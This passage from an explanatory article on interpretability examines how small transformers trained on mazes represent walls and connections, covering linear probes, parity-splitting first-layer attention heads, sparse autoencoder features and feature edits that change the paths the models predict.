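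The map could also be there in a form that the probes miss. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes on an Othello model reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when they were "my piece" and "your piece". The model represented the board from the point of view of the player to move. Nobody knows whether a similar change of labels would help with the maze models. A model might, for instance, record which corridor each cell belongs to, which would indicate the walls only indirectly. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying neural networks, advise against concluding from a low probe score that a property is absent.

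The sweep also means that jirpy is not a typical maze transformer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues chose it because it was the best solver, and it turned out to have the most readable map too. Their results show clearly that a transformer can form such a map from a shuffled list, but there is less evidence about how often this happens.

### The grid in the embeddings

The models store some of the grid's layout in their embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the tokens. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, cells close together on the grid tend to have embeddings that are close together too. They measured the distance between cells in steps, ignoring walls, so (0,0) and (1,2) are three steps apart. The correlation appears only at short distances.

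They note that token order can't fully explain this, because the adjacency list is shuffled. But some cues remain, since shuffling keeps the two cells of each connection together and doesn't affect the path.

These cues are probably enough. In any maze, the cell that follows (1,2) in a path must be one of at most four neighbours. The cell (2,3) shares two of these neighbours, (1,3) and (2,2), so similar embeddings for (1,2) and (2,3) would help the model make similar predictions. Cells on opposite sides of the grid share no neighbours and never occur in the same connection, so arranging their embeddings in a particular way would do little to improve predictions. This may be why the correlation fades with distance.

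The embeddings cannot contain a map of a particular maze, though, because the embedding layer is a lookup table that processes each token on its own. It gives (1,0) the same vector whether or not there is a wall between (1,0) and (2,0), since that information is in other tokens. The embeddings only reflect what all the training mazes had in common. The wall probes are the more interesting result because their success depends on something the network computed from this particular list.

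### When the map appears

If a model needs a map to solve mazes, the map should appear around the time it learns to solve them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested this by training new probes on copies of both models saved at different points during training. In jirpy, the map became more readable during the same periods when maze-solving accuracy improved most sharply. A later version of the work, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), presents this overlap as one of its main findings. The smaller model, hallway, never developed a clear linear map.

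The authors compare the sharp improvements to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples after a long period of training. Earlier research had linked grokking to the formation of structured representations. The authors call their own result "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a causal role.

This caution is justified because many things in a network improve at the same time during training, and a common cause could produce the same pattern. For example, jirpy may have learned to match up the two cells of each connection, which both improved its paths and made walls readable at the path marker. In that case, the paths would have improved even if the model never used the copy of the map at that token. The timing does count against the possibility that the map was readable from the start because of the architecture or the input format.

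The contrast with hallway also has several possible explanations. The poster attributes it to the task, since hallway only had to follow corridors, and this is plausible because following a corridor doesn't require gathering all the connections in one place. But hallway is also a much smaller model than jirpy, and its training differed in other ways besides the lack of forks. A fairer test would be to train two models of the same size in the same way, one on mazes with forks and one on mazes without them.

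### Decodable and used

Even a perfect probe would show only that the walls can be decoded from the vector. Lee and colleagues distinguish this kind of claim, about formation, from claims about whether the model uses the walls. A claim about formation concerns the step from the input to the representation, and the test is whether a linear probe can predict the property with an acceptably small error. A claim about use concerns the step from the representation to the output, and the test is whether changing the property in the representation changes the output to match. They argue that either claim only makes sense for a specific model, location, property and set of inputs. The 2023 result is a claim about formation, where the model is jirpy, the location is the path marker and the property is the walls.

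Probes can read information from a network that the network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from these networks. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a version trained on mixed tenses and 50% for chance.

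Much of this came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. The same architecture reached only about 61% accuracy when its embeddings started out random. The maze models are trained from scratch, so they can't have got a map this way. But in another experiment, using artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can also learn a property that is pure noise for their task.

Another example is a transformer that counts objects in images, which Huang and Chang (2025) studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* using probes and activation patching. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on an image with two objects and an image with one. If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, the model uses something in that activation.

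The model gives its answer from a special summary token. Halfway through the network, probes could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token between runs had no effect until the final layers. Copying the image patches that contained objects could change the answer in the middle layers, where probes read the count from them poorly, but did nothing in the last layers, where probes read it very well. Using probes alone, Huang and Chang would have identified the wrong tokens in both the middle and final layers.

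Two facts suggest that jirpy's map is less incidental than tense was in those sentence networks. The model can't solve unfamiliar mazes without information about connections, so it must use that information somewhere. It also learned only from its predictions of the path, so training never directly rewarded it for storing the list. It is still uncertain whether the model uses this particular copy.

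The map's location at the path marker raises some doubt about whether the model uses it. The next token is always the origin, which the model can copy from the prompt without knowing about any walls. On full 6×6 mazes, jirpy did this correctly every time. If the model uses the map at the path marker, it must do so at later positions, when attention heads attend back to that token. This is possible, since the first real decision comes just one token later. But the same attention heads operate at every position with the same weights, so they might assemble a map at each cell of the path, where the model needs it, and also at the path marker as a side effect.

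Two kinds of experiment could help settle this. Amnesic probing removes the information a probe has found and checks whether behaviour changes. If w is the direction the probe reads, the edited vector is

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

After this change, the vector has no component along w, so the probe gets the same reading for every maze. If jirpy then began to walk through the corresponding wall, the direction would affect its behaviour. If nothing changed, this would not prove that the map is unused, because the adjacency list and any other copies would still be available. The other option is to copy the component along w from a run on a different maze and see whether the path changes to fit the new wall. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to find candidates for tests like these.

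In Othello, such tests worked. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that adding simple vectors to the model's activations changed its internal board, and its moves changed accordingly. But a probe's direction isn't always a good one to edit along, because the probe is trained to use anything that helps predict the label, whether or not later layers respond to it. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a probe for truthfulness in a language model with 9 billion parameters. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features aligned only with the probe changed 6%.

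Spies and colleagues report that attempts to edit mazes along the probe directions largely failed, and they turned to sparse autoencoders to find directions that do change the path.

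## Which attention heads gather the connections?

The first step towards using a connection is to bring its two cells together at one token. Spies and colleagues found heads that do this in the first layer of both their models, Stan (learned position encodings) and Terry (rotary position encodings). These connectivity heads copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it.

In 2023, Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for important heads in hallway with direct logit attribution, which would probably have missed such heads. This method measures how much a head's output at the current token directly pushes the model towards the correct next token. A head that writes to a semicolon early in the prompt can affect the predicted path only through later heads, so the method doesn't count that effect.

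### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head with two formulas, one for its attention scores and one for what it copies. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i before the layer, then

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

The query-key matrix W_QK combines the learned query and key matrices and is used to compute the scores that determine the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The value-output matrix W_OV combines the matrix that extracts information from position j with the one that writes it into the residual stream at position i.

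To show that the two parts can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice. The first run records the attention weights, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In the second run, each head just multiplies its inputs by a fixed matrix and takes a weighted sum of the results. Heads in the same layer also work in parallel and add their outputs, so researchers can analyse them one at a time.

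First-layer heads are the easiest to analyse because they read only the token embedding, plus a position vector in Stan's case. Multiplying W_OV by the embedding of (1,2) shows what the head would copy from that cell in any maze, without running the model. Both matrices still need checking, because a head might attend strongly to a cell whose embedding W_OV maps to almost nothing, and then the attention would have little effect.

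### Two cells at one semicolon

In `(a) <--> (b) ;`, cell b is one position before the semicolon and cell a is three positions before it. At each semicolon, the connectivity heads attend one or three positions back and add what they copy to the semicolon's residual stream. Together the heads cover both cells, so after the first layer this residual stream contains information about both a and b.

Three of the eight first-layer heads in Stan gather the connections, as do all four in Terry. The other five in Stan show no similar pattern. Spies and colleagues illustrate the attention on only one 6×6 maze, but report that it looked much the same on every input they examined.

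It matters that each connection has its own semicolon. Take a block of four cells with these two possible pairs of connections:

```
(0,0) --- (0,1)        (0,0)     (0,1)
                         |         |
(1,0) --- (1,1)        (1,0)     (1,1)
```

Both versions mention every cell exactly once, so if one token added up all the cells, the total would be the same for both and wouldn't show which cells are connected. Gathering each pair at its own semicolon keeps the pairs separate. The map at jirpy's path marker presumably also depends on an earlier step of this kind, though nobody has shown which of jirpy's heads perform it.

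Transformers trained on other graphs also have such a step. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer model that finds paths through trees with 16 nodes. Its edge list consists of pairs of tokens without separators, and the first-layer head copies the first node of each pair to the position of the second. A linear probe reading the whole edge from the second position had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. At the first position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because attention can't bring in information from a later token.

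That model needs to copy only one node per edge because the token it copies to already contains the other. The maze models copy both cells to the semicolon, which originally contained neither. The semicolon is a neutral place to store the result because it is the same token in every connection. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in two-layer transformers trained on shortest paths. Their edge lists have a marker after each edge, and heads in the second layer attend to the markers of edges that contain the current node or the target.

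Attention heads can gather an edge simply by copying information from the preceding token. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) mathematically constructs a two-layer transformer that performs depth-first search exactly, and its first layer does only this copying. A fixed number of heads is enough for a graph of any size, as long as the positional encoding lets a head select a token at a given distance. The construction still works if the copy loses up to almost a quarter of its strength. It needs some tolerance because attention always gives a little weight to other tokens.

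### Even cells and odd cells

Call a cell even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, like the squares of one colour on a chessboard. In Stan, L0H3 (head 3 in the first layer, counting layers and heads from zero) attends to whichever of the two connected cells is even, and L0H7 attends to the odd one, whether that cell is one or three positions back. The third head, L0H5, splits its attention between the two positions more often, but it sometimes takes over from L0H7.

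The start of the 3×3 example from the first section shows how this would work:

| Semicolon at | Connection | L0H3 attends to | L0H7 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1,2) <--> (0,2) | (0,2), 1 back | (1,2), 3 back |
| 8 | (2,0) <--> (2,1) | (2,0), 3 back | (2,1), 1 back |
| 12 | (0,0) <--> (0,1) | (0,0), 3 back | (0,1), 1 back |
| 16 | (2,2) <--> (1,2) | (2,2), 3 back | (1,2), 1 back |

A step to a neighbouring cell changes either the row or the column by one, so it always leads between an even cell and an odd one. Each of the 84 possible connections in the 7×7 grid therefore joins one of the 25 even cells to one of the 24 odd cells, and one head for even cells and one for odd cells can together collect both ends of any connection.

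Spies and colleagues report the split but don't give this explanation, which is an inference. Given the geometry, though, the split seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Any route between two neighbouring cells has an odd number of steps, even if a wall forces a long detour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the same fact in 2023 to explain why an adjacency head in hallway sometimes attended to cells several steps away along the path.

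### How the weights produce the pattern

Since the input to Stan's first layer is the sum of a token embedding t and a position vector p, each attention score splits into four parts (ignoring a step that rescales the vectors):

score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ + tᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ

The first part depends only on the tokens at the two positions, and the second only on the positions themselves. Spies and colleagues examined both parts for L0H3.

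They arranged the position scores in a grid, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. The strong positive scores form a roughly diagonal band, but only in every fourth row. They think this is probably why the heads attend one or three positions back from a semicolon. In row 40, for example, the strong scores would be in columns 39 and 37.

Elhage and colleagues explained how a head can select a fixed distance even when every position has its own vector. If those vectors follow sine waves, moving a fixed number of positions along the sequence rotates the vector, and W_QK can learn that rotation. A general rule like this would produce a band in every row. Stan's band has gaps, which suggests that its position vectors also encode where semicolons occur. This is easy to learn because semicolons in the list are always at multiples of four.

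The token scores explain which of the two cells each head attends to. In the grid of L0H3's token scores, the clearest pattern is in the row for the semicolon's query. Spies and colleagues plotted this row's scores on the maze, colouring each cell by how well its key matched the query, and the even cells stood out. The same analysis explains why L0H7 and L0H5 attend to odd cells.

Elhage and colleagues warn that query-key scores aren't comparable between different queries. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change attention, because the weights are then scaled to sum to 1. The semicolon's distinctive row is therefore only moderate evidence that the head specialises in semicolons. The parity pattern doesn't have this problem, since it comes from comparing cells within a single row.

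Invented numbers can show how the two kinds of score work together. Suppose a head adds 6 to the score of a token one or three positions back, adds 3 for an even cell, and gives everything else 0. The even cell in the current connection then scores 9, the odd cell 6, and even cells in other connections 3. At position 100, after 25 connections, the attention would be as follows:

| Scores used | Even cell of this connection | Odd cell of this connection | All other tokens |
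|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 45% | 45% | 11% |
| Token only | 3% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Both | 89% | 4% | 6% |

Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. The head splits its attention equally between the two cells when it uses position alone, and spreads it over even cells throughout the list when it uses token identity alone. It singles out the right cell only when it uses both position and token identity.

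The value-output matrices show the same division. Spies and colleagues multiplied each connectivity head's W_OV by every cell's embedding and measured the length of the resulting vector. This length shows how strongly the head would write that cell if it attended to the cell. For L0H3, the vectors are long for even cells and short for odd ones. For L0H7 and L0H5, the pattern is mostly reversed.

This agreement is better evidence than the attention pattern alone, because W_QK and W_OV are separate sets of weights and don't have to match. But the two aren't fully independent, because training adjusts what a head copies from a cell mainly when the head attends to that cell. Once a head begins to attend to even cells, its W_OV will tend to specialise in them.

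### The vector for one connection

Spies and colleagues calculate what the three heads write for a connection with this formula:

v = Σₕ Σ_c a_c^h W_OV^h t_c

Here h runs over L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7, and c runs over the two cells of the connection. t_c is the embedding of cell c, and a_c^h is head h's attention from the semicolon to c, averaged over 100 examples.

For the connection (1,2) <--> (0,2), the formula has six terms, one for each combination of head and cell. Suppose L0H3 pays 0.9 of its attention to the even cell (0,2) and 0.05 to the odd cell (1,2), L0H7 does the opposite, and L0H5 pays 0.6 to the odd cell and 0.3 to the even one. These weights are again invented. Writing W₃, W₅ and W₇ for the value-output matrices of the three heads, the vector is

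v = 0.9 W₃t₍₀,₂₎ + 0.05 W₃t₍₁,₂₎ + 0.05 W₇t₍₀,₂₎ + 0.9 W₇t₍₁,₂₎ + 0.3 W₅t₍₀,₂₎ + 0.6 W₅t₍₁,₂₎

The second and third terms are small for two reasons: the head pays little attention to the cell, and its W_OV produces only a short vector for cells of that parity. The fifth term is also fairly small, because L0H5 mainly copies odd cells. What remains is approximately

v ≈ 0.9 W₃t₍₀,₂₎ + (0.9 W₇ + 0.6 W₅) t₍₁,₂₎

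The vector has one part for the even cell and one for the odd cell. The connection between (1,2) and (2,2) would have the same odd part as any other connection that includes (1,2), but a different even part. In principle, a later head could use the shared part to find all of these connections.

The formula covers only part of what happens at the semicolon. It leaves out anything the heads copy from the position vectors, as well as the other five heads and the feed-forward network that follows. Even so, after a correction for a feature that all connections share, the formula's vectors closely match the connection features that Spies and colleagues found separately with sparse autoencoders. Replacing the heads' outputs also changes those features.

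### Why split by parity?

Two heads that attended one and three positions back, regardless of parity, would also collect both cells. Their drawback is that the result would depend on the order in which the cells were written. Let head P copy the cell one position back and head Q the cell three back. Then the two ways of writing the same connection give different vectors:

`(1,2) <--> (0,2) ;` gives W_P t₍₀,₂₎ + W_Q t₍₁,₂₎

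`(0,2) <--> (1,2) ;` gives W_P t₍₁,₂₎ + W_Q t₍₀,₂₎

If the two orders of a connection produced different vectors, later layers would have to learn that both stand for the same open passage. With a parity split, the even head copies (0,2) and the odd head copies (1,2) whichever cell is listed first, so the vector is about the same. The maze-dataset documentation page *maze_dataset.tokenization.modular* warns that if a list gives each connection in only one order, a model may treat a path differently depending on whether it crosses the connection in the listed order.

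A single head could also produce the same vector for both orders by paying equal attention to the two cells. It would have enough dimensions for all 49 cells, because heads normally share a model's width equally, which gives each head in Stan 64 dimensions. But equal attention requires nearly equal scores. If one cell scores just 1 higher than the other, it receives 73% of the attention that goes to the two. A parity split doesn't need such precise scores, because it works best when they are far apart.

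This may help, but it can't be necessary, because Cohen and colleagues found that even models with only one head per layer could learn to find shortest paths. Models with more heads were more accurate and learned faster. The researchers shuffled the order of the two nodes in every edge and relabelled all the nodes at random, so the models had no fixed division into even and odd nodes to use. Some graphs can't be divided this way, because if three nodes are all connected to each other, any split into two groups puts two neighbours in the same group.

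Training a model with the library's option that always puts the smaller coordinate first would test this explanation. With the order fixed, heads that select by position would also give each connection a consistent vector, so splitting by parity would have less of an advantage. If the model still developed a parity split, that would count against the explanation.

### After position 100

Stan's pattern changes partway through long lists. For semicolons up to position 100, the heads attend one and three positions back. After that, they attend five and seven positions back. Each connection takes up four tokens, so they then collect the two cells of the previous connection.

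The change comes almost exactly where the full 5×5 training lists end. Those lists have 24 connections, with the last semicolon at position 96. Position 100 holds the marker that closes the origin, and the path begins at 105. If the lists of the sparse 6×6 training mazes rarely went much further, Stan's later position vectors were trained mostly on markers and path cells. In a full 6×6 maze, the list runs to position 140, so the same vectors are needed to help find the cells of a connection, for which they had little training.

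Copying the previous connection does limited harm, because a later head that attends to connections containing (1,2) can do so just as well at the wrong semicolon. If all three heads shifted completely, one connection near position 100 would appear at two semicolons, and only the last connection in the list would be missing. Many mazes would still be solvable, since the loss would matter only when the route used that connection. The shift therefore can't fully explain why Stan fails on longer lists, so the poorly trained position vectors probably cause trouble in later layers as well.

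Terry doesn't show this shift, as expected, because its rotary encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. Distance alone can't indicate which tokens are semicolons, so Terry must identify them from the tokens themselves.

### Terry's less tidy division

All four of Terry's first-layer heads gather connections, and at every semicolon at least one of them attends strongly to the cells one and three positions back. Each head's role is harder to determine because the lengths of its value-output vectors don't form a clear chessboard pattern over the whole grid. Spies and colleagues suggest that each head may specialise in even or odd cells within a certain region of the maze.

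A regional division could work just as well, as long as some head covers the even cell and some head covers the odd cell of every connection, including those that cross between regions. Terry solves nearly as many mazes as Stan, so its way of gathering connections is evidently good enough.

Both models use first-layer heads to collect the two cells of a connection at the semicolon after it. This similarity is better supported than the difference in how their heads divide the cells, because each model is a single training run and another run of either might divide them differently. The difference may come from the positional encodings, but it may also come from the number or size of the heads, since Stan has twice as many, each presumably half as wide.

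## How are connections stored, and does the model act on them?

By the end of the first layer, the vector of 512 numbers at the semicolon after a connection holds information about both cells. The vector also reflects the semicolon token itself and, in Stan, its position in the list. To change one connection alone, researchers need to know which part of the vector represents it. Spies and colleagues searched for these parts with sparse autoencoders, then switched them on and off to see whether the model's path changed.

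### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the general form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the original vector, z is the list of feature activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. In the simplest version, σ just replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction adds up these directions in proportion to their activations. Training minimises

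L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises activation, which pushes the SAE to use few features for each vector. This penalty also makes every activation somewhat too small, an effect called shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) readjusted the activations of such an SAE on a toy network, and they rose by 22.5%.

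Spies and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream just after the first layer's feed-forward network. Each SAE has 2,048 features, four times the dimension of the residual stream. Training took about a million steps with α = 0.01. On average, about 21 features are active per token in Terry and 28 in Stan, roughly 1% of the total.

The usual reason to give a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more features than the model has dimensions is superposition, the idea that networks store more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Superposition is not obviously necessary in the maze models, since 512 dimensions have room for a separate perpendicular direction for each of the 84 possible connections in a 7×7 grid. But the heads build each connection's vector from one part for each of its two cells, so connections that share a cell overlap anyway. An SAE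 can still separate them because a feature can stay at zero unless both parts are present.

Replacing the original vectors with the SAE's reconstructions left the average prediction error unchanged, at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. Replacing them with zeros raised it to 8.52 and 8.61. This is good evidence that Stan's SAE preserves the information the model uses, but weak evidence for Terry's, because Terry's error barely depends on these vectors. The errors are also surprisingly high. If they are ordinary cross-entropy losses, guessing evenly among the 60 tokens in the vocabulary would give 4.1. The average probably includes the shuffled adjacency list, which the models had no reason to learn to predict. The models also still produced the same paths with the reconstructions, which is more convincing evidence.

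### Finding the feature for a connection

At first, Spies and colleagues compared the active features in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not others. Adding a connection can change the solution, so features related to the path changed as well, and the relevant features didn't all change by the same amount.

They then trained a decision tree for each connection to predict, from the features at a semicolon, whether that connection was present. Each tree used 10,000 examples, half with the connection and half without. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether feature 250 is above some threshold, so the tests in the finished tree show which features it relies on.

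In Terry, one feature per connection is almost always enough. Feature 250, for example, represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, the decision trees use a feature specific to each connection together with feature 1422, which appears for every connection. Spies and colleagues call feature 1422 a somewhat generic "semicolon" feature.

Terry's feature for (4,4) <--> (4,5) peaks at an activation of 4.7. In Stan, the specific feature for this connection peaks at 12.0 and the generic one at only 1.5. Stan's strongest examples include the connection in both orders, so one feature covers both, as expected from the parity split between its heads. Terry's five strongest examples all list (4,4) first, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if order made no difference.

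The role of the generic feature is less clear. Its value must vary between semicolons, because otherwise a tree couldn't use it to distinguish between them. Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan doesn't fully separate its map from information about position. This would also explain why Terry has no such feature. Terry's rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, so whatever its semicolons have in common should be nearly constant. An SAE can include a constant part in each connection's feature with little penalty, but a common part that varies with position needs its own feature.

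On this account, the number of features depends partly on how the SAE divides up the vector, which is a reasonable worry about SAEs in general. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one example with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. SAEs with the kind of loss shown above were more stable than a popular newer type. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Removing the features that reappeared nearly every time damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones.

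Spies and colleagues trained a second SAE on Stan and found the same two-part code. A single repeat is limited evidence, but the code is unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights. Researchers can also check the connection features against a known meaning, which most features of language models lack. Many of the other features in both maze models are harder to interpret and respond to a wide range of tokens.

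### Would a single direction have worked?

A two-part code could make edits along a probe's direction go wrong. Suppose a probe for one of Stan's connections finds the direction c + 0.3g, where c is the connection-specific direction and g the generic one, both of length 1. Adding 12 units of this direction brings the specific feature to its natural peak, but it also adds 3.6 units of the generic feature, which never rises above about 1.5 without an edit. The edited semicolon is then unlike any that the later layers received in training.

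Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit mazes along probe directions failed. The explanation may well apply to Stan, but the earlier probes read jirpy's path marker, where connections don't have their own semicolons. Those edits could also have failed because jirpy doesn't use that copy of the map, or because it can fall back on the adjacency list. Editing Stan's activations at the semicolons along both probe directions and SAE features, using the same examples, would distinguish between these explanations.

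SAE features can help locate an effect but capture less of it than a probe's direction does. In the language model that Tiwari and colleagues studied, removing the whole probe direction for truthfulness changed the answer on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features that were both aligned with the probe and important to the answer changed it on 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random features.

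The closest independent test of map edits also didn't need an SAE. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. The researchers found a direction for each intersection by comparing the model's average activations, and these directions did better than linear probes. They then changed the model's representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to its destination and checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. Requiring success in only one scene is a lenient standard, and the edit changes the taxi's position on a fixed map, not which streets connect. Still, the result shows that fairly simple directions can be enough to control how a transformer uses a map.

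### Do the connectivity heads write these features?

Spies and colleagues found the connections in two ways. The attention analysis predicted what the first-layer heads should write at a semicolon, and the SAE found features there without using any information about the heads. If both methods are right, the directions they give should match.

To compare them, the team used cosine similarity:

cos(v, f) = (v · f) / (‖v‖ ‖f‖)

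Here v is the vector that the three connectivity heads write for a connection, calculated from their weights and average attention, and f is the SAE's direction for the same connection. The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For Stan, the match was excellent, but only when f combined both parts of the code:

f = (connection-specific direction) − 0.6 × (generic direction)

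The team chose the coefficient of −0.6 because it gave the highest similarity. This inflates the result slightly, but adjusting one number shared by all connections can do little to make dozens of different vectors match.

SAE activations can't be negative, so no real semicolon contains the two features in this proportion. The minus sign is most likely needed because each connection-specific direction still includes some of what all semicolons have in common. Subtracting part of the generic direction removes this shared part and leaves what the heads contributed. If so, the SAE has separated the two parts of Stan's code imperfectly.

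The cosine comparison doesn't show whether later layers respond to a somewhat different direction from the one the heads write, or whether the feed-forward network alters the vector before it reaches the SAE. So the team also tested the heads inside the running model. They took a maze with a given connection and replaced one head's output at the connection's semicolon with that head's average output over 500 examples without the connection. They then measured how much the connection's SAE feature changed.

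In Stan, the features depended on the connectivity heads, and the heads divided the grid between them much as they had in the weight analysis. The team scaled each head's effects so that its largest was 100%, so the results show where in the maze each head matters most, but not which head matters more overall. In Terry, replacing the heads also had noticeable effects, but, as in the attention analysis, they formed no clear pattern.

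### Opening a wall inside the model

These checks establish where the features come from, but not whether the model acts on them. A feature's success in a decision tree does not reliably show that the model uses it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares ways of predicting the effect of removing a single SAE feature from a language model. Predictions based on probes got the direction of the effect wrong far more often than predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature.

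Spies and colleagues therefore edited the features directly. They replaced the vector at each semicolon with its SAE reconstruction and changed the activation of one feature:

h′ = ĥ + (z′ − z) d

Here d is the feature's direction, and z and z′ are its activations before and after the edit. To add a connection, they set z′ to the highest value they had observed for that feature in a small dataset. To remove one, they set z′ to 0. They made the edit at every semicolon, because a connection that is missing from the list has no semicolon of its own. For removals, editing at every semicolon made little difference, since the feature is almost always exactly 0 at the semicolons of other connections.

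In their worked example, the team adds the connection between (1,2) and (1,3) in Terry. The maze in the prompt has a wall there, and Terry solves it correctly with the unedited reconstruction in place. When the team raises feature 250 to its maximum at every semicolon, Terry instead writes the path that would be correct if (1,2) and (1,3) were connected, even though the prompt still doesn't list that connection.

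A smaller, invented example shows how an extra connection changes the right answer:

```
before                   after
(0,2) --- (0,3)          (0,2) --- (0,3)
  |         |              |         |
(1,2)     (1,3)          (1,2) --- (1,3)
```

Before the edit, the only route from (1,2) to (1,3) goes over the top and takes three steps, but afterwards the direct route takes one. Opening a wall in a spanning tree always creates exactly one loop. If the way round the wall was L steps long, the loop has L + 1 connections. A route that used m of those L steps can now go round the other side in L + 1 − m steps. This is shorter only if m is more than half of L + 1, so many edits leave the correct path unchanged. Researchers learn something from an edit only when it changes the correct path.

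The full experiment used 200 examples for each connection feature. The team included only mazes that the model had solved before the edit. They counted an edit as successful if the model then behaved as if the connection had been added or removed. They give Terry's success rates only in a chart, but report that additions worked more often than removals. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases.

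If the edit changes the correct path, a model that ignored it would score zero, so 35% is clear evidence that Stan uses these features. A random disturbance would also be unlikely to produce the one path that fits the new maze. A useful further check would be to measure how often an equally large edit in a random direction sends the model through the same wall. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a language model's personas, 36 of 50 random directions at one layer had some consistent effect on the text, though few had the kinds of effect the real features had.

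Stan's remaining 65% of failures could come from the edit itself. With the extra feature switched on everywhere, each semicolon represents two connections at once, which never happens in training. If a connection's vector is mostly the sum of its two cells' parts, some of these combinations are ambiguous. A semicolon that contains both (0,2)–(0,3) and (1,2)–(1,3) has the same four cells as one that contains (0,2)–(1,2) and (0,3)–(1,3), so later layers could read it as two horizontal passages or two vertical ones. The feed-forward network may add information that resolves the ambiguity, but Stan's features closely match the vectors its heads write, which suggests that each connection's vector is mostly the sum.

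The strength of the added feature also matters, so later layers evidently don't treat these features as simple on-off switches. In a second version of the experiment, the team set the added feature to 10 in every case instead of using its own maximum, and the edits mostly worked less well. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), a value of 10 is more than twice the peak of 4.7 in Terry but below the peak of 12.0 in Stan. The same value can therefore be too strong for one model and slightly weak for the other.

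### Is adding really easier than removing?

All removals failed in Stan, but this is not evidence about its features. Removing a connection from a spanning tree would split the maze in two, so the test has to start with a maze that has one extra connection. Stan fails on connection lists longer than those it trained on, so it failed on these mazes before the team edited anything. Only Terry's results can therefore be used to compare adding connections with removing them.

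Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. This is plausible because the prompt format lists connections and never walls. But the two edits also differ in several ways unrelated to how the model represents mazes.

Additions and removals differ most obviously in size. In a maze with 24 connections, an addition writes the feature at full strength at 24 semicolons, while a removal deletes it at just one. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) makes the related point that several common edits of SAE features all push along the same direction and differ only in how far. An addition in Terry pushes much harder in total, so it might well have more effect even if the model treated presence and absence alike.

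Removing a feature can also leave other traces of the connection. The two cells are still in the adjacency list, where later heads may be able to read them, and other features at the semicolon may carry part of the same information. *Many Are My Names* avoids removing features for both of these reasons. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour the researchers knew it was connected to. Adding a feature doesn't have this problem, because the new signal is present however many other copies exist.

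Bal describes another way that adding a feature can change the output when removing it doesn't. In a toy network with known features, some SAE features never activated when the property they matched was present, so removing them had no effect, but adding them still changed the output strongly. This can't be the main explanation in Terry, because the decision trees selected features that do activate when the connection is present.

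Finally, the two tests start from different mazes. An addition starts from a spanning tree, the only kind of maze in Terry's training data, and any new route is at least two steps shorter than the old one. A removal starts from a maze with a loop, and if the removed connection was on the route, the new route is at least two steps longer. Removing a connection also leaves behind a semicolon that stands for no connection, which never occurred in training.

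A fairer comparison would replace one connection with another at a single semicolon. The addition and the removal would then be about the same size, and the semicolon would still represent exactly one connection. The researchers could also blank out the removed connection's two cell tokens for the later layers. If adding a connection still worked better than removing one, that would be much stronger evidence that the model relies on the presence of connections more than on their absence.

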